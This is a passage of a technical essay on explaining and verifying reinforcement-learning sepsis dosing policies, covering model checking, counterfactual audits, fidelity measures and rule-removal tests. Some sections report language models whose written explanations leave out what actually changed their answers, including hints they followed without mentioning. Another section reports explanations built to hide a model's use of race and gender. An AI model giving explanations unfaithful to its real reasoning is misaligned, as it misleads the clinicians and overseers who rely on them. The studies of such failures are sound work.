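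Tao and colleagues call the rules guardrails that prevent dangerous actions. A shield would fit that description better, because in Delphi a rule adds support for an action, and training can reduce the weight of any rule, including one from a guideline. If doctors in the records often departed from a guideline and their patients did well, the guideline's rule could lose most of its influence. That change might be right, or it might reflect the kind of misleading pattern the guideline rules were supposed to correct.

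### The gate and the written explanation

A gate combines the rules' support with the network's Q-values. Tao and colleagues call the results joint neural-symbolic Q-values, and the patient gets the action with the highest one. The gate's formula is in the paper's appendix, and the main text describes the gate only as a confidence-weighted mechanism that dynamically balances the two.

The formula matters a great deal, as a simple invented version shows. Let the gate give the rules a weight of $g$ and the network $1-g$, with Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The network gives a high vasopressor dose 0.70 and a medium dose 0.60. The rule supports the medium dose with 0.463, and no rule supports the high one. The joint values are

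$$\text{medium: } 0.60\,(1-g) + 0.463\,g \qquad\qquad \text{high: } 0.70\,(1-g)$$

The patient gets the medium dose if $g$ is above about 0.18 and the high dose if it is below, even though the same rule applies with the same support in both cases. So nobody can tell from the support alone whether the rule affected the treatment.

Once Delphi has chosen an action, the language model DeepSeek-V3 writes the explanation. It receives three kinds of information:

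1. The patient's measurements, subgroup and causal graph.
2. The network's Q-values, and the rules that apply to the patient with their learned weights.
3. Guideline rules that support the recommendation.

Delphi's explanation can at least include rules and Q-values used in the calculation, which is better than asking a language model to justify a dose without any record of how the system chose it. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) describes a system closer to the second approach. After its policy chooses an action, software searches a sepsis knowledge base for passages relevant to the patient and the action, and a language model uses them to write a rationale. The passages may be accurate and the rationale persuasive, but they would be relevant to the chosen dose even if the policy had picked it for a bad reason.

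Delphi's list omits the weight that the gate gave to the rules, so the language model can't distinguish a decisive rule from one that merely agreed with the network. It also omits any guideline rule that counts against the recommendation. A doctor deciding whether to override a dose would probably want to see that rule first.

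## The view that the network should be tested against logical statements

Other researchers keep the network as the policy and use logic to test it. In their view, a clinician doesn't need to read the whole policy as rules if she can ask precise questions about it and get exact answers. She might ask how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. This approach doesn't simplify the network, so the network keeps its full performance, and there is no surrogate whose decisions could differ from the network's.

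This approach also suits questions that a doctor can't answer from a list of rules. A rule gives the dose for the next four hours, but a doctor can't predict from it how many patients will be on the maximum dose two days later, since that also depends on how patients respond to treatment.

### Turning a policy into a Markov chain

The method is called probabilistic model checking, and it needs a model of how patients change, such as the transition probabilities that Komorowski and colleagues calculated for the AI Clinician. This kind of model is a Markov decision process. Once a policy fixes the action in every state, only the probabilities of moving between states remain. The model is then a Markov chain, and each patient's stay is a path through it.

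Researchers write their questions in a temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. The usual choice is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). Its operator "eventually", written $\Diamond$, means that something is true at some point on the path. A clinician could use it to ask for the probability that the policy ever withholds vasopressors while pressure is low:

$$P_{=?}\big(\Diamond\,(\text{low pressure} \wedge \text{no vasopressor})\big)$$

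The operator "until", written $\mathcal{U}$, requires one statement to hold at every step until another becomes true. This query asks for the probability that a patient survives without ever having a high SOFA score:

$$P_{=?}\big(\neg\,\text{high SOFA}\ \ \mathcal{U}\ \ \text{survived}\big)$$

A query can also have a time limit. *Safety-Aware Apprenticeship Learning* (2017) gives the example of asking whether the probability of reaching an unsafe area within 10 steps is below 5 percent. With four-hour steps, a limit of six steps would cover one day.

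### A four-state example

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, by Dennis Gross, includes a simplified model small enough to solve by hand. In the model, a patient starts in state 0 and may pass through state 1 before surviving or dying.

| State | Action | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | state 1 (70%) or survival (30%) |
| 0 | B | state 1 (40%) or death (60%) |
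| 1 | A | survival (80%) or death (20%) |

The probability of eventual survival from state 1 is 0.8. A policy that chooses A in state 0 therefore gives a survival probability of 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86, and a policy that chooses B gives 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These are the only two policies, so these are the highest and lowest achievable probabilities.

If state 1 means severe organ failure, the patient's probability of surviving without it is 0.3 under A, because 86 of every 100 patients survive and 56 of those pass through state 1. Under B, the probability is 0.

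Real patients can stay in one state for several windows or return to it, so working backwards isn't enough. If a patient in state 1 stayed there with probability 0.5, survived with 0.4 and died with 0.1, her chance of survival $x_1$ would appear on both sides of the equation: $x_1 = 0.5\,x_1 + 0.4$, which again gives 0.8. A larger model has one equation for each state:

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, \pi(s))\; x_{s'}$$

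with $x = 1$ for survival and $x = 0$ for death. A program called a model checker solves them all together. To find the best policy instead of testing a given one, it looks for the action in each state that makes $x_s$ largest.

This procedure works easily with a neural network because the software only has to run the network once in each state and record the action, without interpreting the weights. COOL-MC, a tool introduced for this purpose in *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), passes the resulting chain to the model checker Storm. COOL-MC begins at the starting state and adds only states that the policy can reach, which helps when the full model is too large to build.

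### The ICU-Sepsis benchmark

Gross applied COOL-MC to the same benchmark on which Zhang and Mi tested their shield. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas built this benchmark in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024) from the records of about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III. They kept the AI Clinician's four-hour windows and 25 actions, grouped the windows into 713 clusters, and added three states for survival, death and the end of the stay. The only reward is 1 for being alive after 90 days, and it is not discounted, so the value of a state is the patient's chance of survival.

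Many doses appear rarely or never in a given cluster. Choudhary and colleagues treat a dose as available in a cluster only if doctors gave it there more than 20 times. If a policy chooses any other dose, the model uses the average result of the available doses instead. Partly for this reason, a policy that picks doses at random has a survival rate of 78 percent, the same as the doctors' estimated policy. The best possible policy reaches 88 percent.

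The substitution makes the benchmark poor at detecting dangerous doses. If doctors hardly ever gave stable patients the maximum of both treatments, a policy that did so would appear to perform about as well as choosing at random among the usual doses.

### What the model checker found

Gross added a starting state that sends patients to the clusters in the same proportions as in the records. The resulting model has 717 states and 25 actions. The checker then calculated the lowest and highest probabilities that any policy could produce. In the table, "high" means roughly the top quarter of values and "low" the bottom quarter.

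| Event | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| The patient survives | 0.633 | 0.8751 |
| The patient survives without ever having a high SOFA score | 0.2986 | 0.4667 |
| SOFA score and lactate are both high at some point | 0.2047 | 0.4145 |
| SOFA score is high at some point | 0.4428 | – |
| Blood pressure is low at some point | 0.5274 | – |

These figures give a scale for judging any policy on the benchmark. A policy with 80 percent survival, for example, would be better than the doctors' 78 percent but well short of the maximum.

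Each figure may come from a different policy, so a hospital might not be able to get the best value in every row at once. Gross calls a high SOFA score "largely unavoidable" because no policy gets its probability below 44 percent. But "eventually" includes the first step, so this probability also counts patients who arrive with a high score, which no treatment could prevent. A policy could also give real patients a lower chance of survival than the minimum of 0.633, because the model replaces all rare doses.

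Gross then trained a network with four layers of 512 units, first to copy the best policy that Storm had found. The network was trained further with reinforcement learning, while a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. It reached the maximum survival of 0.8751, which is unsurprising because it had been trained on optimal actions. Gross trained it anyway because Storm's policy is a table of state numbers, whereas the network takes 47 measurements as input and could in principle be used for new patients.

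The resulting chain still had all 717 states, but the number of possible transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045. Storm could then analyze patients' treatment over a whole stay. The network recommends the maximum level of both fluid and vasopressor in only 2.8 percent of states, but about 10 percent of patients reach one of those states. More than half of patients get the maximum fluid level without a vasopressor at some point. About 22 percent survive without the policy ever recommending treatment.

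The last figure may include some patients who survive "without treatment" only because of ties in the model. If doctors gave only one treatment often enough in a cluster, the model assigns all 25 actions the same effect there, so "no treatment" is as good a choice as any other.

### Feature pruning and permutation importance

To find out which measurements drive the network's choices, Gross used two methods. Feature pruning removes one measurement by setting all the weights that lead from it to zero:

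$$W^{(1)}_{j,i} = 0 \quad \text{for every unit } j \text{ in the first layer}$$

Storm then recalculates survival for the altered network. If removing lactate lowered survival from 0.875 to 0.80, the policy would depend heavily on lactate, and if survival stayed the same, the policy would not need lactate.

Permutation importance replaces one of a patient's measurements with values from other states and records how much the network's choice of action changes. The other measurements and the network's weights stay the same. This produces a ranking of the measurements for each state, which COOL-MC can use in further queries, such as how likely a patient is to reach a state where lactate matters most.

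The fluid dose from the previous four hours was the most important measurement by both methods. Removing it reduced survival the most, and it ranked first in 93.4 percent of states, or about 670 of the 717. Every patient reaches one of these states with probability 1, but this adds little because nearly all states qualify.

Gross concludes that the policy may have learned simply to continue or adjust the last dose, without really responding to the patient's condition. Such a policy could fail in a hospital where past doses relate differently to patients' conditions.

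### Did the policy learn a dosing habit?

The network's training gives reason to doubt that it merely repeats the last dose. The network copied Storm's policy, which assigns an action to each state number without using any measurements. Since the network achieves the same survival as Storm's policy, its action must be the best, or tied for the best, in practically every state that matters. Repeating the last dose could only achieve this if it were nearly always the best choice.

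In this benchmark, the habit of keeping the dose close to the previous one might come from the doctors and the benchmark's design. Recent fluid is one of the measurements that define the clusters, and doctors probably often continued a similar dose. The 20-case limit then removes most of the exceptions, so the best available dose in a cluster could tend to resemble the previous one.

Another possibility is that the network uses the fluid dose to identify the cluster, since the average dose may be slightly different in almost every one. Every patient in a cluster gets the same 47 numbers, which are the cluster's averages, so the network only receives about 700 different inputs. With about 820,000 weights, it has ample capacity to memorise the correct action for each input. Changing the fluid dose would then produce another cluster's action, even if the network had learned nothing about how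 one dose should follow another.

The units could also distort the ranking. Fluid doses vary by hundreds of millilitres and lactate by a few mmol/L, so without scaling, shuffling the fluid dose would usually change the network's input far more than shuffling lactate. Choudhary and colleagues supply normalised cluster averages, which would prevent this, but Gross doesn't state whether the network received them in that form. Units are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because fluid balance is also an input and can be as large as the fluid dose.

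Three further experiments could help to settle the matter:

1. Train another network without the previous fluid dose. If it also reaches 0.8751, the other 46 measurements are enough to identify the best action.
2. Round the fluid dose to its five dose levels and recalculate survival. Rounding keeps the information a dosing habit would need but removes the small differences that identify a cluster. *COOL-MC* (2026), a study of bridge maintenance, already uses this technique under the name of feature lumping.
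3. Calculate survival under a policy that simply repeats the last dose.

Depending on the last dose is not necessarily a fault, because a doctor adjusting a drip has to know its current rate. Choudhary and colleagues warn that vasopressor doses should change gradually, and that a policy based only on the current state may change them abruptly. *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?* (2024) includes the previous doses of both fluid and vasopressor in its models of how doctors treat sepsis. Gross's result is a good reason to investigate the network further, but it doesn't establish that the policy neglects the patient's condition.

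### Exact answers about an approximate model

Storm's answers are exact for the model, but they are only as accurate about real patients as the model is. The benchmark's records come from one hospital between 2001 and 2012, and treatment has changed since. Clustering also obscures differences between patients.

Small design decisions can greatly affect the best possible survival. It rose from 88 to 96 percent when Choudhary and colleagues made doses available after more than 5 cases instead of more than 20, as in the AI Clinician. They suspect that the best policy was exploiting rare treatments that had gone well by chance. Storm would have calculated the 96 percent just as exactly. Even with 21 cases, the standard error of a transition probability can be about 11 percentage points, so the records are far too imprecise to justify the four decimal places in 0.8751.

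Choudhary and colleagues found that 30 versions with different random starting points for the clustering had similar properties, but other choices matter more. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, ran more than 17,000 evaluations on a public sepsis dataset and found that the performance of reinforcement learning methods varied significantly with how researchers set up the decision problem.

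Storm's check is also limited to the network's actions for the cluster averages. On a ward, the network would receive a patient's own measurements, which lie between those averages, and it might recommend a different dose. A hospital could avoid this by first assigning each patient to the nearest cluster, but then it could use Storm's table and wouldn't need the network.

COOL-MC also requires a fixed list of actions and a policy that depends only on the current state. The state can include the patient's history, but this makes the model larger.

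Finally, somebody has to think of the right statements to test. When a policy fails a check, the checker can return a counterexample, a minimal part of the model that contains the forbidden behaviour, as *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning (Extended Version)* (2023) describes. For a sepsis policy, this could be a handful of states and doses that doctors could review. *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Safety Properties from Examples in Relational Domains* (2022) presents an algorithm that takes a policy and some labelled states and finds PCTL statements that fit them. An expert can then read statements that she hadn't thought to test, although she still has to choose the labels.

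### The Counterfactual Clinical Audit

Researchers can test a policy without a model of how patients change. They alter a patient's measurements and check whether the recommended dose moves in the direction that medical guidance implies. For example, they might test the statement "IF lactate rises and nothing else changes THEN treatment does not decrease".

*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, by Ren and Liao, turns this idea into a procedure called the Counterfactual Clinical Audit, which is meant to detect a particular error in what policies learn from records. Doctors sometimes withdraw vasopressors because a dying patient is moving to comfort care. The records don't label these decisions, so a policy may learn that very high lactate calls for less treatment, contrary to the Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines.

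Ren and Liao audited two networks trained on MIMIC-III. MedDT is trained to imitate doctors and receives their earlier doses as inputs. HCT-RL doesn't receive the earlier doses, and its training gives less weight to common treatments and includes conservative Q-learning. MedDT scored better than HCT-RL on the usual measures but worse in the audit. Its mean squared error in predicting doctors' doses was 0.0098, compared with 0.0742 for HCT-RL, and its estimated value was 65.3, compared with 63.4.

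| Audit | Desired result | MedDT | HCT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add random noise to creatinine | little change in dose | 0.060 | 0.032 |
| Raise lactate | treatment increases (correlation near +1) | −0.67 | +1.00 |
| Lower blood pressure, with and without other signs of shock | vasopressor rises faster with the other signs | no difference | rises faster |

In the lactate audit, Ren and Liao set every patient's lactate to the same level $\ell$ for 24 hours and left everything else unchanged. They did this for 15 levels, from 2 standard deviations below average to 5 above. At each level, they calculated the average size of the treatment, with the fluid and vasopressor doses combined into one number:

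$$\bar{A}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert \pi(\text{patient with lactate } \ell) \big\rVert_2$$

HCT-RL's treatment rose by about 10 percent over the range, while MedDT's fell by about 15 percent at moderate to high levels, then partly recovered. The usual measures had missed this worrying result. The study's abstract attributes the fall to vasopressors, but the result doesn't show which treatment fell because the calculation combines vasopressors with fluids. The correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the change, so a steady rise of 0.1 percent would also score +1.00.

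The cause is also uncertain. Ren and Liao say it is comfort care, but without labels they couldn't check this directly. The two networks differ in both inputs and training, so comparing them doesn't show that hiding the earlier doses caused the difference. The lactate and blood pressure results each come from a single training run.

The other two audits are easier to pass for the wrong reasons. A policy that gave every patient the same dose would do perfectly on the creatinine audit. Creatinine also reflects kidney function, so a doctor might well consider it when deciding on fluids. The blood pressure audit compares how steeply the vasopressor dose changes in the two scenarios:

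$$\Delta = |\beta_{\text{with other signs}}| - |\beta_{\text{pressure only}}|$$

Because the formula uses absolute values, a policy would also get a positive score if it *reduced* the dose as pressure fell, and did so faster in patients with other signs of shock. Plotting the doses would reveal this mistake.

Without retraining, HCT-RL still gave more vasopressor on newer MIMIC-IV records when the other signs of shock were present, while MedDT gave the same amount or less. Ren and Liao did not report the lactate audit for these records. They regard the audit as a minimum safety test because a policy can respond in the expected direction without improving survival.

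### A reason for one dose

None of these methods gives the doctor a reason for the dose chosen for the patient with a MAP of 55 and a lactate of 3.8. A model checker could change the dose in the patient's state and recalculate her chance of survival, perhaps getting 71 percent for a medium vasopressor dose and 69 percent for a high one. In this benchmark, those figures are the Q-values of the two doses. Permutation importance might show that the previous fluid dose mattered most, but not how it mattered.

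The doctor would learn more from a what-if test on this patient alone. She could change the lactate input from 3.8 to 2, run the network again and see whether the recommended dose changes. If it did, she would know that lactate affected the recommendation. She still wouldn't know whether the network had learned that high lactate is a sign of poor blood flow, or only that it helps to identify a group of patients in the old records.

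## Do the stated rules match what the policy does?

A doctor who reads a rule next to a recommended dose will assume that the policy gives this dose to every patient who meets the rule's conditions, and that this patient is getting it because she meets them. Researchers usually check only how often the rule's dose matches the policy's. This doesn't test whether the policy chose the dose for the reason the rule gives, and even the match rate is easy to misread.

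### Fidelity and the value gap

Fidelity is the expected agreement between the rules and the network over a distribution $d$ of patient states:

$$F_d = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\pi_{\text{rules}}(s) = \pi_{\text{net}}(s)\}\big]$$

The expression in brackets is 1 when both choose the same action and 0 when they don't. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), which extracts readable policies for video games, reports fidelity as a percentage of states. That percentage is hard to interpret without $d$. Suppose some rules match a sepsis network in 99 percent of stable states and 60 percent of shock states. The 60 percent figure is the relevant one for the doctor treating the patient with a MAP of 55, but overall fidelity depends on how common shock is. If 5 percent of the recorded states are shock, fidelity over those records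 is 97 percent. If the network's own doses would leave patients in shock 20 percent of the time, fidelity over the states it would produce is 91 percent.

Fidelity also counts every mismatch equally. The value gap takes the consequences into account:

$$G = J(\pi_{\text{net}}) - J(\pi_{\text{rules}})$$

$J(\pi)$ is the expected return if $\pi$ chose every dose, so a positive gap means the rules describe a worse treatment than the one patients get from the network. Even a large gap does not harm anyone directly, because the surrogate never chooses a dose.

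### A rule that never treats

If a policy withholds vasopressors in 90 percent of states, the rule "never give a vasopressor" has 90 percent fidelity. It is wrong about every patient who gets the drug. Reporting agreement separately for each dose exposes the problem, because the rule scores 100 percent where the policy gives nothing and 0 percent everywhere else. Another remedy is Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

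$$\kappa = \frac{F - F_{\text{chance}}}{1 - F_{\text{chance}}}$$

A rule that ignores the patient's data and always gives the same answer would match this policy 90 percent of the time, so $F$ and $F_{\text{chance}}$ are both 0.9 and $\kappa$ is zero.

A sepsis system that compares a policy with doctors' choices has the same weakness. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment*, by Kumar, Saran and colleagues, uses four actions: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both. Its reinforcement learning agent agreed with the recorded treatment 80 percent of the time. But when doctors had given fluids alone, the agent chose the same treatment in only 15 percent of cases, and when the agent chose fluids alone, doctors had done so only 5 percent of the time. Combining the agent with two other models raised agreement from 15 to 60 percent in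 the cases where doctors had given fluids alone, but overall agreement rose only 3 points, to 83 percent, so the overall figure doesn't show most of the improvement.

The value gap can also make the "never treat" rule look harmless. Suppose one patient in ten goes into shock, and withholding vasopressors from these patients lowers their survival from 60 to 40 percent. Averaged over all patients, the gap is only 2 percentage points.

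### Agreement over a whole stay

If the rules match the network at 95 percent of steps and errors are independent, they match at every step in about half of stays of average length (14 steps), but in only $0.95^{18}$, or 40 percent, of full 72-hour stays (18 steps). In the other 60 percent, the doctor reads at least one rule for a dose that the network did not choose. Matching at every step in 95 percent of full stays would require a fidelity of about 99.7 percent per step.

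Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they all fell on the same 5 percent of patients, the rules would match the policy at every step in 95 percent of stays and at no step in the rest. If no patient had more than one error, only 10 percent of stays would match at every step. Fidelity per step is the same in both cases as it is with independent errors, so researchers should count the fully matching stays directly. Errors concentrated in a few patients may be more dangerous, because those patients probably have something in common.

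### Equal value, different treatment

Rules can have a value gap of zero even if they rarely choose the same action as the policy they are meant to explain. On the ICU-Sepsis benchmark, choosing doses at random gives 78 percent survival, the same as the doctors' estimated policy. But because there are 25 actions, the random policy would match the doctors' choice in only 4 percent of states.

A simulator at least makes it possible to measure the gap between the stated rules and what the policy does. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) simplifies tree policies for control tasks and simulated robots by trying one edit at a time, running the policy again after each edit, and measuring how its return changes.

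Hospital records don't allow this, and the estimates used instead can be too noisy to be useful. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to imitate doctors and estimated its value in two ways. True values lie between −1 and 1. A learned model of outcomes gave 0.58 for the imitator and 0.57 for the doctors. A "doubly robust" estimate, which corrects such a model with reweighted records, gave −0.48 for the imitator and 0.67 for the doctors. The imitator's 95 percent interval ran from −0.82 to 0.90, nearly the whole range of possible values.

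The reweighting makes the estimate imprecise. It gives more weight to patients whose recorded doses the new policy would probably have chosen, and it multiplies the weights across every step of a stay. After multiplication, the 500 test patients carried as much information as 2.5 equally weighted ones. A surrogate with 98 percent fidelity might have a value gap of 0.02, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish that from a gap of 0.5.

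### Same doses, different reasons

Two sets of rules can agree with a policy equally often but give different reasons for its actions. In an invented example, a network gives a vasopressor only when pressure is low and lactate is high. One surrogate rule set consists of the rule "IF pressure is low THEN vasopressor", and another consists of the rule "IF lactate is high THEN vasopressor".

| Patient state | States out of 100 | Network | Pressure rule | Lactate rule |
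|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure and high lactate | 20 | drug | drug | drug |
| Low pressure only | 5 | none | drug | none |
| High lactate only | 5 | none | none | drug |
| Neither | 70 | none | none | none |

Each surrogate has 95 percent fidelity. For the 20 patients who get the drug, both surrogates predict the right treatment but include only half the reason for it. Software that withholds rules when they disagree with the network would still show these rules, because they agree with the network for these patients.

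A what-if test reveals that the pressure rule is incomplete. When the lactate of the patient with a MAP of 55 is lowered to 1, the network no longer recommends the drug, although her pressure is still low. Raising only her pressure shows that the lactate rule is also incomplete. Saulières notes that explanations based on such changes are under-represented in reinforcement learning.

These tests need care because an altered patient record may be medically impossible. The policies that Pei and colleagues tested receive systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure. Raising only the mean makes the three pressures inconsistent, and the network's output for that record may not reflect how it treats real patients. It would be better to change all three together.

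Even rules that match every action a policy takes don't establish why it takes them. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained 100 networks to drive a simulated taxi, using the same data and varying only the random starting weights. Model checking established that 82 of them behaved identically while completing five jobs. Gross and colleagues then ranked the inputs by how strongly small changes in them affected each network's output. The rankings differed, with some networks more sensitive to fuel than to the taxi's position, for example, and others the reverse. Rules that matched one of the 82 in the states it visited would match them all, so they could not show how the networks differed.

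Many of the published rankings differ by only a place or two, and gradients are an imperfect guide to what a network uses. Results on a longer task provide clearer evidence. Of five networks that always completed five jobs, two never completed seven, one did so about 18 percent of the time, one 94 percent of the time and one always. A hospital choosing among networks that gave identical doses on its old records could face the same problem when it began to admit different kinds of patients.

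An explanation can also mislead by design. In *"How Do I Fool You?"* (2020), Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, who co-developed VIPER, built misleading explanations of a black box that used race and gender to make bail recommendations. The explanations closely matched its outputs but replaced race and gender with correlated features, which made participants with a background in law more willing to trust the model. A surrogate for a sepsis network could mislead in the same way by accident if its tree algorithm picked a measurement correlated with the one the network used.

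### Removing a rule to see if it mattered

In systems that combine rules with a network to choose a dose, the rules are part of the calculation, but a rule may apply to a patient without affecting her dose. Two invented patients illustrate this in a system whose gate gives the rules a weight of 0.3 and the network 0.7. For both patients, the rule about low pressure and high lactate supports a medium vasopressor dose with a strength of 0.463, and no rule supports a high dose.

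| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's Q-value for the medium dose | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Network's Q-value for the high dose | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Joint value of the medium dose | 0.643 | 0.559 |
| Joint value of the high dose | 0.455 | 0.490 |
| Value of the medium dose without the rule | 0.504 | 0.420 |
| Dose with the rule | medium | medium |
| Dose without the rule | medium | high |

Both doctors would read that the patient needs a medium dose because her pressure is low and her lactate is high. For patient B, this is true in that the rule changed her dose from high to medium. Patient A would have had a medium dose without the rule, and the explanation leaves out whatever led the network to choose that dose.

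The test is to remove the rule and see whether the action changes. If $a(s; R)$ is the action that the system chooses in state $s$ with the set of rules $R$, then rule $k$ is decisive when

$$a(s;\, R) \neq a(s;\, R \setminus \{k\})$$

This takes one extra calculation per rule, so software could do it for every recommendation. A hospital could then show doctors only the decisive rules, or label the others as consistent with a choice the network had already made.

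Removing one rule at a time can miss a reason when several rules support the same dose. Suppose a second rule also supports patient B's medium dose with 0.463 and the system adds the two supports, giving the medium dose a joint value of 0.698. Removing only one of the rules leaves it at 0.559, which is still higher than the high dose's value, so the chosen dose doesn't change. Removing both changes the choice to the high dose. The software should therefore look for the smallest group of rules whose removal changes the dose.

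In the example, the gate's weight stays at 0.3 when the rule is removed. If the weight depends on the rules' confidence, as it appears to in Delphi, the software has to recalculate it. Retraining the whole system without the rule would be a different test, because the network might then learn to compensate for the missing rule.

Tao and colleagues tested a version of the whole system without rules, and it matched doctors' choices less well at each time step, with an F1 score of 0.40 instead of 0.56. The rules therefore seem to influence some recommendations, but this result doesn't show whether they influenced a particular patient's dose. Delphi's main text reports no removal test on individual decisions.

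### Explanations written by language models

Delphi's language model receives the rules and Q-values, but the one that writes explanations in the system by Kumar and colleagues receives nothing from inside the policy. In that system, two classifiers, XGBoost and TabNet, first estimate the probability of each treatment. If either gives fluids or vasopressors a high enough probability, the system recommends that treatment, whatever the reinforcement learning agent would have chosen. The language model's input does not identify which of the three models made the choice.

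One of the two published rationales gives "persistent hypotension (MAP < 65 mmHg) and elevated lactate" as the reason for a vasopressor. This reason is medically sound, but some evidence suggests that the system may not have used it. Kumar and colleagues trained an XGBoost classifier to predict treatments and ranked its inputs. Blood oxygen and platelets ranked far above MAP, ethnicity ranked above systolic blood pressure, and lactate was not among the eight measurements they listed. If the XGBoost model that helps choose the treatment works in a similar way, a patient's ethnicity could affect her treatment even though the rationale cites her lactate. The ranking covers all patients, so it can't establish what happened in any one case. Changing only the ethnicity input for one patient would show whether it affected her treatment.

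The published settings also suggest that the wording is unstable. The language model ran at a sampling temperature of 4.7, which makes unlikely words much more likely, so it could generate different reasons for the same patient and treatment on different runs.

Pei and colleagues are more explicit about the limits of such text. In their system, a language model trained on doctors' choices proposes eight doses, some of them usually identical, and a separate network called the critic picks the one with the highest estimated value. A second language model then writes the rationale from the chosen dose and up to four recent sets of measurements. It is not given the critic's values, and Pei and colleagues say that the rationale does not describe the computation that produced the dose. A clear benefit of this design is that persuasive text cannot change the treatment.

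Pei and colleagues tested 1,000 rationales and found that they cited shock more often as lactate rose and kidney trouble more often as creatinine rose. The rationales therefore reflect the patient's chart, but they do not explain why the critic scored, for example, a medium dose higher than a low one, since high lactate could have justified either. The training examples also came from a language model that was given the whole stay and its outcome when it explained the doctors' recorded treatments. They removed the outcomes from the examples but acknowledge that some hindsight may remain.

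Recent tests on medical questions suggest that a language model's explanation may be unreliable even when the model makes the decision itself. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5. Each model had to list its reasoning steps and quote the part of the question that each step relied on. When Afolabi and colleagues blacked out one of these quotations and asked again, the answer changed only about 10 percent of the time.

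That figure probably overstates the problem, because an answer can have several sufficient reasons, like patient B's two rules. Afolabi and colleagues also found that removing steps corrected wrong answers more often than it spoiled right ones, but this comparison relies on only 8 to 14 wrong answers per model. Their experiment with hints is more convincing because they knew what had changed the answer. When a hint pointed to a wrong answer, the models chose that answer in 74 to 85 percent of cases. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, and Claude mentioned it about half the time.

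*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) applies a similar test to decisions about whether a patient is eligible for a drug trial. If a system rules a patient ineligible because of her kidney function, changing the record to show adequate kidney function should make her eligible. When the study edited patients' records to remove all the stated obstacles, language models reversed their decision in 26.6 to 65.0 percent of cases, depending on the system.

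A clinician judged only about 80 percent of a sample of the edits to be valid. Even if every invalid edit had left the decision unchanged, the best system would have reversed its decision in only about 81 percent of the valid cases, and the worst in about a third. Asking one system directly which changes would make the patient eligible raised its reversal rate only from 48.9 to 57.7 percent.

The study's own system, VERDICT, uses language models to translate the trial's criteria and the patient's record into logic, and a solver to make the decision. The solver also calculates the smallest set of changes that would reverse the decision, so those changes always work on the translated record. The translation can still introduce errors, and in one test, mistakes in translating the criteria affected 10 of 363 decisions. The same design would suit guideline rules for sepsis, but it can't explain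 a Q-value, because the solver would need a logical statement of how the network computed it.

Making an explanation more accurate or informative does not ensure that it is faithful to the policy. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which tested language models on 150 medical questions, argues that accuracy and consistency are misleading signs of faithfulness. In *Why2Speak* (2026), further training raised the share of explanations that named the correct type of intervention from 38 to 47 percent, but the study concludes that this is not evidence of more faithful reasoning. *Translate Policy to Language* (2025) trains a language model to explain a policy's decisions without telling it what they were, so it can't simply restate them. Even then, an explanation can let a reader predict a dose but name lactate when the network had responded to the SOFA score. *A rubric landscape for evaluating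 clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends testing faithfulness separately, by changing the inputs and observing the answer, because nobody can judge it from the text alone.

### Rules that outlive the network

Hospitals will retrain their networks as treatment changes and new records accumulate, and rules extracted from an old network may no longer describe the new one. Suppose a tree matches the old network in 98 percent of states, and the new network differs from the old one in 6 percent. The tree must then match the new network in between 92 and 96 percent of states. This overall figure doesn't show which patients the errors affect. If the hospital retrained the network to change how it treats shock, the new errors will mostly concern patients in shock.

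Retraining can change a policy's behavior even when the data stay the same. Gross and colleagues trained 100 taxi networks on identical data, and 18 behaved differently from the main group. Some of these 18 never completed the five jobs. A hospital that repeats its training with a different random start should therefore test the old rules against the new policy.

Delphi's extracted rules help determine the dose, so they can't become outdated descriptions of the policy the way a surrogate can. But they may keep the earlier network's choices in place after the new network has learned better ones. A removal test would help here too, by identifying the patients for whom an old rule still overrides the new network.

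### How the four views respond

Supporters of extraction can reply that their best trees hardly ever disagree with the network. Lan and colleagues reported a fidelity of at least 0.998. If errors are independent, a tree with that fidelity would match the network at every step in at least 96 percent of 18-step stays. This largely answers the worry about long stays, but it doesn't show that the tree and the network use the measurements in the same way. Supporters would also have to check that both respond the same way when someone changes a measurement.

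Using the rules themselves as the policy avoids most of these problems, provided the hospital runs exactly the rules the doctor reads and not a soft version of them.

For systems that combine rules with a network, the removal test is a good way to check whether the stated rules match what the policy does. It is easy to run, though the result may be unwelcome. If the rules decided the dose for only 5 percent of patients, the system would be a neural policy with occasional corrections, and its explanations would have to make clear that the network chose the doses for the other 95 percent.

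Supporters of model checking can offer the most exact measurements of agreement. After marking every state in which the rules and the network choose different doses, they can ask for

$$P_{=?}\big(\Diamond\ \text{different doses}\big)$$

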